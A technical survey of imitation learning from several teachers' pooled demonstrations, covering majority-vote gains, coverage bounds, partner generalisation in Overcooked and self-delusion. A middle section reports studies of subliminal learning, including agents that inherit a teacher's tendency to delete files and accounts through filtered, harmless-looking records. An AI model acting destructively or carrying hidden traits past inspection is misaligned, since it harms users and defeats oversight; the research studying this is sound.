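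At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above any player in their data. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. In games by the weakest network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often move sensibly and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

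The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are too alike for a vote to help. Consistent with this, the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. But most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so there can be no literal vote. The network has to generalise from similar positions, which the theory does not cover.

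*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to specialist teachers, which do not all face the same situations. It uses weights of the same form as wᵢ(o) and describes three ways in which a student can outperform its teachers. In skill denoising, all experts cover the same inputs and the student averages out their separate mistakes, as in chess. In skill selection, experts cover different inputs and the student follows whichever expert is more common on each input, ideally the better one. In skill generalisation, the student combines knowledge from several experts to handle inputs that none of them covered.

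For skill selection with two teachers, A and B, they derived a condition that must hold if the student is to beat both by sampling. Let r_A(o) and r_B(o) be the teachers' expected rewards in situation o. The student's reward is w_A r_A + w_B r_B, so its lead over teacher A is w_B(r_B − r_A) and its lead over teacher B is w_A(r_A − r_B). Both leads must be positive on average over the test situations, and adding them gives

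E[(r_A(o) − r_B(o)) · (w_A(o) − w_B(o))] > 0.

To beat its best teacher, the student must tend to give each teacher more weight where that teacher is better. If each of two teachers always succeeds in its own half of the situations and always fails in the other half, each averages 0.5. A student that always gives a weight of 0.9 to the teacher that succeeds in the current situation averages 0.9, even without greedy play. Such weighting is necessary but not sufficient, since no mixture can beat a teacher that is best in every situation.

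Abreu and colleagues tested all three modes with simulated experts who wrote short texts about a fictional world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. In the denoising experiment, each expert had a random 20% of the facts right and false versions of the rest. A language model trained on texts by 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. For a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common. When the model sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's, as the theory predicts.

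In the selection experiments, each expert had only 1% or 10% of the facts right, concentrated in particular topics. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to those topics. An expert that was right about 10% of a topic wrote down each of its facts with a probability of 10% at the strictest setting and 28% at the loosest. With enough experts, the model's accuracy came close to 100%, and it was higher when the experts kept more strictly to what they had right.

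Generalisation was harder, as the researchers found with questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, such as the award won by the screenwriter of a given film. The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for a baseline that guessed the most common answer of the right type. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact (the screenwriter's name), its accuracy rose above 60%. Writing down that fact turns the problem back into skill selection, because each of the two facts falls within some expert's knowledge.

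### Errors the teachers share

A majority vote corrects the teachers' mistakes only if the teachers make different ones. If three teachers each choose correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, and with eleven such teachers it is right 92% of the time. If they all fail in the same situations, the figure stays at 70% regardless of the number of teachers. A greedy student, which always takes the most common action, can even do worse than one that samples. If 60% of the pooled records for a situation show the same mistake, the sampling student makes it 60% of the time and the greedy student makes it every time.

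Trained teachers can share errors because they often have a common origin, whereas human chess players learn from different books and opponents. Sheng and Paleja's teachers practised with the same five teams and earned a bonus from the same predictor. If the predictor overrated some habit, all the teachers could pick it up, and pooling their demonstrations would not remove it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

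A student can also pick up traits that no record displays. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in language models and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt the teacher to be obsessed with, say, cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

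The result is compatible with the mixture formula. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce, and the student learns to match them. But the training data contain no questions about animals, so d(o) is zero for those questions and the student's answers depend on how the network generalises. A parameter change that reproduces the numbers can also alter those answers. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that when teacher and student start from the same parameters, a training step on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student towards the teacher's behaviour, even on inputs outside the training data. They found little transfer between models with different starting parameters.

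Later studies have reached different conclusions about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices whose size is set by a number called the rank. The effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 8.9% before training.

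*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued on theoretical grounds that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without one, including when they trained all the parameters. They ran thousands of fine-tuning experiments on small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparable control did.

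| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Values above 5% in the middle column would rarely occur by chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. It still strongly affects the size of the effect, at least when the student learns from recorded outputs. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

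Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its full probabilities. Transfer then took fewer training steps, and teacher-student pairs with different starting parameters did about as well as pairs with identical ones. Full probabilities may expose more of the teacher's hidden preferences for the same reason that they reduce noise. But these teachers had acquired their preference in a different way than the earlier teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities.

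The experiment closest to policy cloning used software agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then recorded it on harmless tasks such as listing directories. They discarded every record that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

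Part of this gap comes from the style of the teacher's plans, which were short and made the student commit to an action at once. A control student that learned the same style from a harmless teacher chose destruction in 6.9% of trials. In a further test, where the agents could investigate first and their commands took effect, 33.9% of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. The results varied widely between training runs. In the ambiguous tasks, the three students chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials.

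Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias. A second language model that checked the filtered records found only one suspicious plan in 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the transfer. The selection of tasks left after filtering may have carried some of the bias, because the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records. But transfer also occurred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. The researchers recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, because inspecting the records is not enough. Each of their students learned from one teacher, so it is still unclear how much the records of other teachers in a pool would dilute such a bias.

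## Which situations pooled demonstrations cover

Pooled demonstrations constrain the student only in situations that some teacher recorded. Coverage is the extent to which those records contain the situations that matter at deployment. The simpler of its two common measures is support, the set of situations that occur in the data. The other, the concentrability ratio, also accounts for how often they occur.

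### Support and the concentrability ratio

As before, d(o) = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(o) is the frequency of situation o in the pool, where αᵢ is teacher i's share of the records. For any policy π with visitation distribution d_π, the concentrability ratio is

C(π) = max over o of d_π(o) / d(o).

If a cook spends 6% of its time facing the pot and 2% of the pool's records come from there, the ratio in that situation is 3, and C(π) is the largest such ratio over all situations. It limits how much larger the student's average error can be in the situations that π visits than in the training data. Since d_π(o) ≤ C(π) · d(o) everywhere,

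Σₒ d_π(o) · error(o) ≤ C(π) · Σₒ d(o) · error(o).

A student that errs on 1% of the pool therefore errs on at most 3% of the situations visited by a policy with a ratio of 3.

For a teacher that contributed to the pool, the ratio is at most 1/αᵢ. The proof takes two lines:

d(o) = Σⱼ αⱼ dⱼ(o) ≥ αᵢ dᵢ(o), because no term in the sum is negative.

Dividing by αᵢ d(o) gives dᵢ(o) / d(o) ≤ 1/αᵢ.

With three equal teachers, each one's ratio is at most 3, and it equals 3 in any situation that only one of them visits.

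The ratio has no such limit for policies that did not contribute to the pool. If the student reaches a situation where d(o) is zero, its ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee. A teacher can also reach such a situation when it plays with a new partner, for example if the partner leaves dishes on a counter that nobody used during recording.

### Three cooks and 1,000 situations

Suppose a kitchen has three positions and 1,000 situations that matter. Each position's teacher visits 400 of them, all equally often, and together the teachers visit 900. Their individual counts add up to 1,200, so some situations must have more than one teacher. In the simplest arrangement, 600 situations have one teacher and 300 have two. If each teacher supplies 4,000 records, the pool holds about 10 records of each situation with one teacher and 20 of each situation with two.

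A single teacher's records give the student examples of 40% of the situations, while the pooled records cover 90%. Sheng and Paleja pooled their teachers for this reason, since each teacher covered only the situations of its own position. The pool also contains twice as many examples of each shared situation as one teacher's records. Each teacher's concentrability ratio is 3 in the situations that only it visits and 1.5 in the ones it shares.

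Competent play probably does not lead to the 100 missing situations, since three competent teachers took 12,000 steps without reaching any of them. For example, an onion may lie where the clean dishes belong, or both cooks may hold dishes while the pot is empty. Such situations tend to follow a mistake, and even a student that errs in 1% of its decisions will almost certainly make at least one mistake during a 400-step game. It could then spend much of the game in situations the teachers never reached, especially if it never learned how to leave them. Recording more games with the same teachers and partners would add examples of the 900 situations already covered but few, if any, of the other 100.

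### How teachers that agree lend each other data

Pooling can also help in situations that appear only a few times in one teacher's records, provided that the other teachers would act the same way there. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues analysed this benefit in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*. Their teachers perform the same task with different priorities. For example, one driver may value speed and another safety. Each teacher is on the Pareto front, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The researchers train a separate student for each teacher, because a single student trained on all the records can end up off the front.

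Their algorithm, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), has three steps:

1. Find every state for which two teachers' records contain different actions.
2. Remove all records of those states from the pool and keep the rest as common data.
3. For each teacher, train a student by behaviour cloning on the common data together with all of that teacher's own records.

Each student thus learns from another teacher's record only if no record in the pool contradicts it.

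The main theorem limits how far each student can fall short of the Pareto front. It assumes a finite number of states, independent records and, for simplicity, teachers that always take the same action in the same state. Let A be the number of states in which all teachers agree and B the number in which at least two differ. Teacher i supplies Nᵢ of the N records, γ is the factor that discounts later rewards, and Cᵢ is teacher i's concentrability ratio over the states where all agree. Then no policy can beat student i's expected return by more than

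εᵢ = [Cᵢ · A/N + B/Nᵢ] / (e(1 − γ)²)

on every objective at once, where e is about 2.718.

Both terms come from counting the states that the records miss. A state that makes up a fraction p of the pool is absent from all N records with probability about (1 − p)ᴺ, so it adds about p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected weight of the missing states. This is at most 1/(eN), because a rare state has little weight and a frequent one almost certainly appears. Where all teachers agree, one record from any of them is enough to learn the right action, so the expected missing weight is at most A/(eN). Multiplying by Cᵢ converts this from the pool's frequencies to teacher i's. Where teachers differ, student i can rely only on its own teacher's records, so the bound is B/(eNᵢ).

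Dividing by (1 − γ)² turns the missing weight into lost return. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of decisions in an episode, and the other is the most return that a single wrong decision can lose when each reward lies between 0 and 1. The theorem requires no records of what follows a mistake, because it assumes that a mistake may lose all later reward.

This example applies the formula to a task with 1,000 states, and the teachers disagree in 50 of them. Each teacher supplies 50,000 records. γ is 0.9, so the highest possible return is 10.

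| Training data for one student | Limit on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Its own teacher's records only | 0.74 |
| Two teachers that visit the agreed states equally often (C = 1) | 0.39 |
| Two teachers, with some agreed state that only this teacher visits (C = 2) | 0.74 |
| Ten teachers that visit the agreed states equally often (C = 1) | 0.11 |

Adding more teachers cannot bring the limit below about 0.04, which comes from the 50 states where only the student's own teacher can help. The third row shows how much the result depends on overlap. Because Cᵢ is a maximum, a single agreed state that only one teacher visits cancels the whole benefit in the formula. The formula can therefore understate the benefit. In the kitchen with three cooks, Cᵢ is 3, so the formula shows no gain from pooling, although pooling doubles the records for half of each teacher's situations.

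The dependence on overlap is unavoidable in general. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues proved that for any offline method that trains one student per teacher, there is a task with two teachers on which the error is at least of this order, up to a constant factor and a cap set by the largest possible loss. They also gave a reason to expect some agreement between teachers. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front are always connected by a chain of policies on the front, each differing from the last in only one state. But two teachers at opposite ends of the front can differ in many states.

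A single student trained on a plain pool, like Sheng and Paleja's, gets the same help where its teachers agree, because all their records there contain the same action. Where walls keep the teachers apart, they share no situations, so pooling their data covers more situations but gives the student no extra examples of any one of them.

### Tests in mazes and on a simulated drone

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran MA-BC 100 times in each of three grid worlds, with two teachers that each pursued a single objective. In one, the Slippery Y-Maze, a corridor of 20 cells leads to a fork with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every action in the corridor carries a 10% risk of death, so an agent that starts at the far end survives the corridor at most about 12% of the time. Both teachers therefore move through the corridor as quickly as possible and separate only at the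 fork, so MA-BC can pool their records of the corridor.

In all three worlds, MA-BC approached the Pareto front with fewer records than separate cloning of each teacher, while a single student trained on the whole pool never reached it. In two of the worlds, raising the chance that an episode began in a random place instead of a fixed one made the teachers' paths overlap more and increased MA-BC's advantage. An engineer who can choose where recordings begin could use random starts to improve coverage with little extra effort.

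Pooled demonstrations can mislead a student when there is very little data, as happened in the Deep Sea Treasure world. In this world, a submarine loses a point for every step, and more distant treasures are worth more. One teacher minimised time and the other maximised treasure. With five recorded episodes from each, the student learning from the time-saving teacher copied the other teacher's actions in cells that its own teacher had not visited. In four of those cells, the copied actions led away from the nearest treasure. With 50 episodes from each, the time-saving teacher's own records corrected three of the four. The algorithm assumes that a teacher with no record in a cell would act as the other teacher did there, so it makes such mistakes until it has a record that contradicts them.

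In continuous control, two teachers almost never reach exactly the same state, so the researchers pooled records from nearby states. They tested this on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, using one teacher that valued agility and another that valued saving energy. A student could borrow a record from the other teacher if the record's state lay within a distance δ of a state in its own teacher's records, and if the two actions differed by no more than its own teacher's policy could change over the distance between those states. A large δ helped when data were scarce but did harm when there were more, because it let in actions the student's own teacher would not have taken. The best δ was smaller with a dataset size of 100 than with 40. The theorem does not cover this version, and the researchers used each teacher's own equations, which are not always available, to calculate how sharply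 its actions could change.

Another variant handles records that do not identify the teacher. It finds the states with conflicting actions and links any two of these actions that occur in the same episode, because one teacher must have taken both. Each linked group then represents one teacher. With three or more teachers, this works reliably only if they all choose different actions in every state where any of them differ.

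### Three sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the student meets at deployment. The situations it meets depend on its own policy, the environment and the mix of tasks, so a change in any of these can cause a shift.

Unless the student copies its teachers perfectly, its mistakes lead it into situations they avoided. This causes a distribution shift even when the student works in the same kitchen with the same partners as its teachers.

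Even a student that copies its teachers perfectly can reach unrecorded situations when the partner, kitchen or timing changes. Human partners, for example, change the timing. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that people typically take three or four actions for every ten game steps, so the researchers slowed their agents down to match. A new partner can also change which action is best in a familiar situation, and then the demonstrations can mislead the student. If the recorded partners always fetched the dishes and the new one never does, putting another onion in the pot may be the wrong choice even in a state that occurs thousands of times in the data.

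The mix of tasks can differ from the pool even if every task is familiar. Suppose the student copies its teachers perfectly but meets their tasks in shares βᵢ instead of αᵢ. Its visitation distribution is then Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ(o), and

Σᵢ βᵢ dᵢ(o) ≤ max(βᵢ/αᵢ) · Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ(o),

so the concentrability ratio is at most the largest βᵢ/αᵢ. If cook 1 supplied 80% of the records and cooks 2 and 3 supplied 10% each, but the student plays all three positions equally often, the ratio is at most (1/3)/0.1, or about 3.3. An average error of 1% on the pool could hide an error of 10% on cook 2's records, which would become 3.3% overall at deployment. The engineer can correct this by giving more weight to the records of cooks 2 and 3, as long as each task has some records. Reweighting does not help with the other two sources when the situations they lead to have no records at all.

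### From self-play to unfamiliar partners

Experiments in Overcooked show how much a change of partner can matter. Most of the agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than by copying, but an engineer might use such agents as teachers. A pool of their games with familiar partners would lack the same situations that their training lacked.

Carroll and colleagues compared self-play agents with agents trained alongside a cloned model of human play. The self-play agents scored very well with each other but far worse with a second cloned human model, built from separate games. A cloned model used directly as the agent generally scored between the two types of agent. Sixty people then each played five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01), though the difference was smaller than in simulation,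 perhaps because people adapted to their partners.

The failures followed from what the self-play agents had practised. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people who did not.

*PopGen* (2026), a study of generated training partners, reports similar failures with partners that do only part of the job. A self-play agent served an average of 5.55 soups per episode with a partner that filled and started the pot. With a partner that filled the pot but did not start it, the agent picked up a dish more than 22 times per episode, never started the pot and served nothing. With each of two partners that served soup but never fetched onions, the agent did almost nothing and never got an onion into the pot. The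 work was possible, since an agent trained with the generated partners added about five onions per episode in the same two pairings.

Carroll and colleagues considered two explanations for such results. The self-play agents may have lacked practice in the states that human partners lead to, or they may have had wrong expectations about what a partner would do. The researchers favoured the second explanation, partly because a planning algorithm, which can plan from any state, also did badly when it assumed its partner would play optimally. But they allowed that training on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance.

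### Testing coverage on its own

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents in self-play and then paired them with one another. They also trained ten more agents that started each episode from a varied set of states. To collect these states, they had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state, repeating this ten times during training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it met the states that other partners lead to but had no chance to agree on conventions with them.

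| Kitchen | Usual starts, own partner | Usual starts, other partners | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting states more than doubled the scores with other partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and almost removed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage explains most of the failures. This fits Forced Coordination well, but 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained in Coordination Ring, and 44 of 104 in Counter Circuit. The remaining gaps could come from states still missing from the saved games or from habits that clash. The test was also mild,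 because the starting states came from games among the same ten agents later used as test partners. Human partners might lead to other states.

The researchers then built a harder version of the game, in which cooks see only nearby tiles and some layouts show the recipe to only one of them. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. In one ring-shaped layout, the cook who knows the recipe can give up points to press a button that reveals it. Self-play pairs tended instead to invent signals that lost no points, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter. Agents trained with varied starts averaged 165 with their own partners and −16 with others, no better than the −12 that agents with the usual starts scored with others. In a layout where a cook can infer the recipe from what the partner puts in the pot, varied starts raised the score with other partners from 36 to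 112. Wider coverage can teach an agent to respond to an ingredient in the pot, because it means the same thing whoever put it there. It can't teach an agent what a new partner means by an ingredient on a counter, because each pair develops its own signals.

### New partners in new kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also wanted to train one agent for arbitrary kitchens, hoping it would have to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined that idea with a varied set of partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They trained six agents by self-play in computer-generated kitchens and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each. They then trained another agent with these frozen versions as partners, again in many kitchens, while also teaching it to predict the next state of the game.

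The researchers varied partners and environments separately in a simple foraging task, in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with several partners. A self-play agent trained with many goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the goal locations and the partners were new, it scored about half as much as the agent that had trained with a variety of both.

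In Overcooked, the new agent scored higher on average across the five standard kitchens than methods that train separately for each kitchen, although it had never trained in those kitchens and the other methods had. In 100 other unseen kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and the new agent still beat self-play across many kitchens. In a study with 73 people and two of the standard kitchens, it also scored significantly higher than all five competing methods.

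More varied partners do not explain the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of each partner population as H(π̄) minus the average of H(πᵢ), which is the equally weighted form of the disagreement term in a pooled student's loss. Across the five standard kitchens, the new agent's partners scored 0.299, while those of a rival method designed for diversity scored 0.429. Practice in many kitchens probably contributed a good deal, and so did the prediction task, since removing it lowered the scores with unfamiliar agents. The researchers still expect the range of partners and kitchens in training to limit how well the agent performs. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports a similar limit for its agent, which can generalise only to teammates that behave like those in its training data.

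Wang and colleagues trained a student to copy specialists' actions and also tested it with simulated partners it had not met. These partners came from the same initial population as those in the training records, and their preferences combined the same kinds of game event. They therefore probably differed less from the training partners than human players would have.

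## What happens when the teachers disagree

A robot arm has to get past a cup in two moves, each to the left or to the right. Two moves in the same direction take it safely around the cup, but one in each direction knocks the cup over. Teacher L always moves left, teacher R always moves right, and each supplies half of the pooled demonstrations. The student observes the cup and whether it is on the first or second move, but not where the arm is.

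By the mixture formula, the student gives each direction a probability of 0.5 at both moves. The four possible sequences are therefore equally likely, and two of them (left then right, and right then left) hit the cup, so the student fails half the time even though both teachers are flawless. More data will not help, because no policy with the same input has a lower cross-entropy loss. The failure rate rises with the number of such moves. With five, only 2 of the 32 possible sequences keep to one side, so the student succeeds once in 16 attempts.

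If the student also receives its own first action as an input, it still picks a side at random but then stays on that side, which solves the problem. Every recording that begins with a left move continues with another, so after moving left the student gives left a probability of 1.

Greedy play is a less reliable fix. If teacher L supplies 51% of the records at both moves, a greedy student goes left twice and is safe. But if teacher R hesitates before its second move, it adds records there, and the majority can switch from left to right between the two moves. The greedy student then hits the cup every time.

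### Mixing at each step or over whole episodes

Step-level mixing picks a teacher at random at every decision, while trajectory-level mixing picks one at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. The expected return of trajectory-level mixing is therefore the weighted average of the teachers' returns. In the cup task, trajectory-level mixing always succeeds, while step-level mixing with even odds succeeds half the time.

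Cloning can produce either result, depending on what the student observes. If the observation includes the arm's position, a student that has moved left continues left without needing any memory, because all the second-move records from the left side come from teacher L.

More generally, a student that sees the full state, including the step number, matches trajectory-level mixing on average. Let dᵢₜ(s) be the probability that teacher i is in state s at step t, and let dₜ(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢₜ(s) be the pool's average. From the definition of the mixture π̄,

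Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢₜ(s) πᵢ(a | s) = dₜ(s) π̄ₜ(a | s).

The left side is the share of step-t records that contain both s and a. The right side is how often the student takes action a in state s, provided that it reaches s as often as the pool does. This condition holds at the first step because the student and the teachers start from the same states. Equal frequencies of states and actions at one step lead to equal frequencies of states at the next, so the condition also holds at every later step. The student's expected return is therefore Σᵢ αᵢ J(πᵢ).

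Similar results are standard in the theory of sequential decisions. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives a version for endless tasks with discounted rewards, in which every policy, even one with memory, can be matched by a memoryless policy with the same visit frequencies. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves a converse for finite episodes, in which choosing a deterministic policy at random at the start can reproduce the visit frequencies of any policy that randomises at each step.

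The student matches the teachers only on average, and only if it has unlimited data and samples actions from its predicted probabilities. If two teachers earn returns of 120 and 80 and supply equal shares of the data, the student averages 100. The student may also switch from one teacher's route to the other's where they cross, so a single episode can look like neither teacher's.

An engineer who has the teachers' files might instead query both teachers in every state and train the student on the average of their action probabilities. This would bring the collisions back, because teacher L would move left even from the right side, making the average 0.5 for each direction wherever the arm is. The pooled demonstrations avoid this because they contain no records of teacher L on the right.

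### Teachers with different aims

Matching the teachers' average can give a poor result when they pursue different aims. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* proves that there is a task in which every teacher is on the Pareto front, yet another policy beats a student cloned from the whole pool by at least 1/(3(1 − γ)) on every objective, even with infinite data. The paper's own, more complex algorithm instead shares data where teachers agree.

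The construction has a single state and three actions. The two objectives could be speed and safety, as in the paper's example of two drivers.

| Action | Reward for speed | Reward for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher A's action | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher B's action | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise, which neither teacher takes | 5/6 | 5/6 |

With equal numbers of records from A and B, the student takes each teacher's action half the time and earns an average of 1/2 per step on each objective. The compromise earns 5/6, so the student earns 1/3 less per step. Summing the discounted rewards multiplies each figure by 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

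At γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 100. The student scores 50 on each objective, while the compromise scores 83.3 on both, so the student loses 33.3 points, or 40%, on each. The loss grows with γ only because later steps count for more. The student makes no copying errors, and its performance doesn't get worse as the episode goes on.

Copying could not have revealed the compromise, since neither teacher ever takes it. Separate students would each score 100 on one objective and 0 on the other. They would stay on the Pareto front because the compromise does not beat either of them on both objectives. How much is lost by pooling therefore depends on the user's priorities. Someone who values speed and safety equally would rate each teacher at 50, the same as the pooled student. Someone who gives speed 90% of the weight would rate teacher A at 90, the compromise at 83.3 and the pooled student at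 50. Drawing one teacher per episode does not improve these averages. The loss also depends on how good the compromise is. If it scored just over 50 on each objective, the pooled student would lose almost nothing relative to it.

Mixing can be harmless, according to the same paper's argument about neighbouring policies on the front. If two teachers are both optimal in every state for the same weighted sum of the objectives, a student that observes the full state can switch between them at any step and remain optimal, because both teachers always pick an action that is best for that sum.

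### Actions as evidence about hidden facts

In the cup task, the student benefits from using its first action to infer which teacher it is following. This works only because the teachers' choice of side does not depend on the environment. If the teachers could see that one side was blocked and chose the other, a left move in the recordings would be evidence that the left was clear. A student that could not see the obstacle would choose a side at random and, after moving left, would treat its own move as the same evidence, even if the left was blocked.

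Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes learns, correctly, that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model itself chooses, without information about where the prize is, it picks each box with probability 0.5 and then predicts a prize with certainty, so it is wrong half the time.

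With repeated choices, the error can sustain itself. In a second example, one of five slot-machine arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The student sees only its past pulls and their results. It starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best, and Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities for an arm after it has pulled that arm once:

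| Result of the pull | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

If the student counts its own choice of arm as evidence, as if an expert had made it, even a failed pull raises the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. An expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any particular other arm, while a failure is only three times as likely on another arm as on the best one, so a failed pull doubles the odds that the arm is best.

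Ortega and colleagues simulated three episodes of 20 rounds with each rule. When the student counted its own choices, it settled on the best arm in one episode and on a wrong arm in the other two. When it ignored them, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of all three episodes.

In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact and h the history so far. A student that clones the recordings perfectly weighs the possibilities by

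p(θ | h) ∝ p(θ) · Πₜ π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ).

This is correct for a teacher's history, but for the student's own history the factor π_teacher should drop out, because the student chose its actions without knowing θ. In causal inference terms, those actions are interventions rather than observations. The factor P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ) should stay, because the environment's responses are still valid evidence about θ.

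More recordings do not remove the problem, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results. When the student's first choice differs from the expert's, the student cannot simply follow another recording that starts with the same choice, because θ may have been different in that recording. A fixed set of recordings lacks labels for the student's own attempts, which a teacher that knows θ could provide.

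How much harm this does depends on which source of evidence is stronger. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) expect little delusion when the environment reveals most of the information about θ, and a lot when the teacher's actions do. Delusion is therefore worse when the teacher is consistent and the environment is noisy. If the expert in the slot-machine example pulled the best arm only 40% of the time and each of the others 15%, a failed pull would lower the odds that the pulled arm is best instead of doubling them.

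In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) mapped this boundary for five arms over 2,000 steps. The offline student matched the expert at some noise levels but failed at others very close to them. It succeeded over a wider range of noise levels when the expert made more mistakes. Where it failed, it repeated its first arm for the whole episode, so it did well only in the one episode in five where that arm was right. Swamy and colleagues call this latching and list reports of it in learned driving, where cars repeated their own steering, braking or acceleration.

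The same study tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the teacher. In one task, the student could see whether it was above or below the target, so its history contained useful clues. Yet adding the last five steps to the input made the cloned student perform worse. Removing memory does not solve the problem either, because a student without memory can never work out a fact that its current observation hides. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a driving example in which the recordings are misleading because one variable, the deceleration of the car in front, is hidden. The cloned policy does no better than chance, accelerating with a probability of 0.5.

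The hidden fact can be the identity of the policy. An abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, calls this predictor-policy incoherence. While generating a sequence of actions, a model implicitly predicts which policy produced them, and that prediction can act as a confounder. In a pool with strong and weak chess players, a sacrifice suggests a strong player who can follow it up, but playing the sacrifice does not give the student that skill.

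### When the recordings omit the context

Self-delusion arises when the student cannot see the hidden fact. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) instead studies a student that can see the context when it acts but learns from recordings of the teacher that leave it out. The student can also practise in the environment, though without seeing any reward.

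The missing information can matter when teachers respond to the same conditions in opposite ways. For example, one teacher goes left on dry days and right on wet days, and is recorded over a period with 70% dry days. Another does the opposite and is recorded over a period with 30% dry days. Both sets of recordings show 70% left and 30% right. A student that does not know the weather on the recorded days cannot tell the teachers apart, and if it copies the wrong one, it makes the wrong choice every day.

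Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general version of this result for settings with at least as many contexts as actions, where the context does not affect how states change and the mix of contexts during recording is unknown. In such settings, two expert policies can produce identical recordings even though, for some rewards, one is optimal and the other is the worst possible policy. Knowing the mix of contexts sometimes removes the ambiguity. In the example, knowing that 70% of the recorded days were dry would be enough to identify the first teacher, but an even split of dry and wet days would not.

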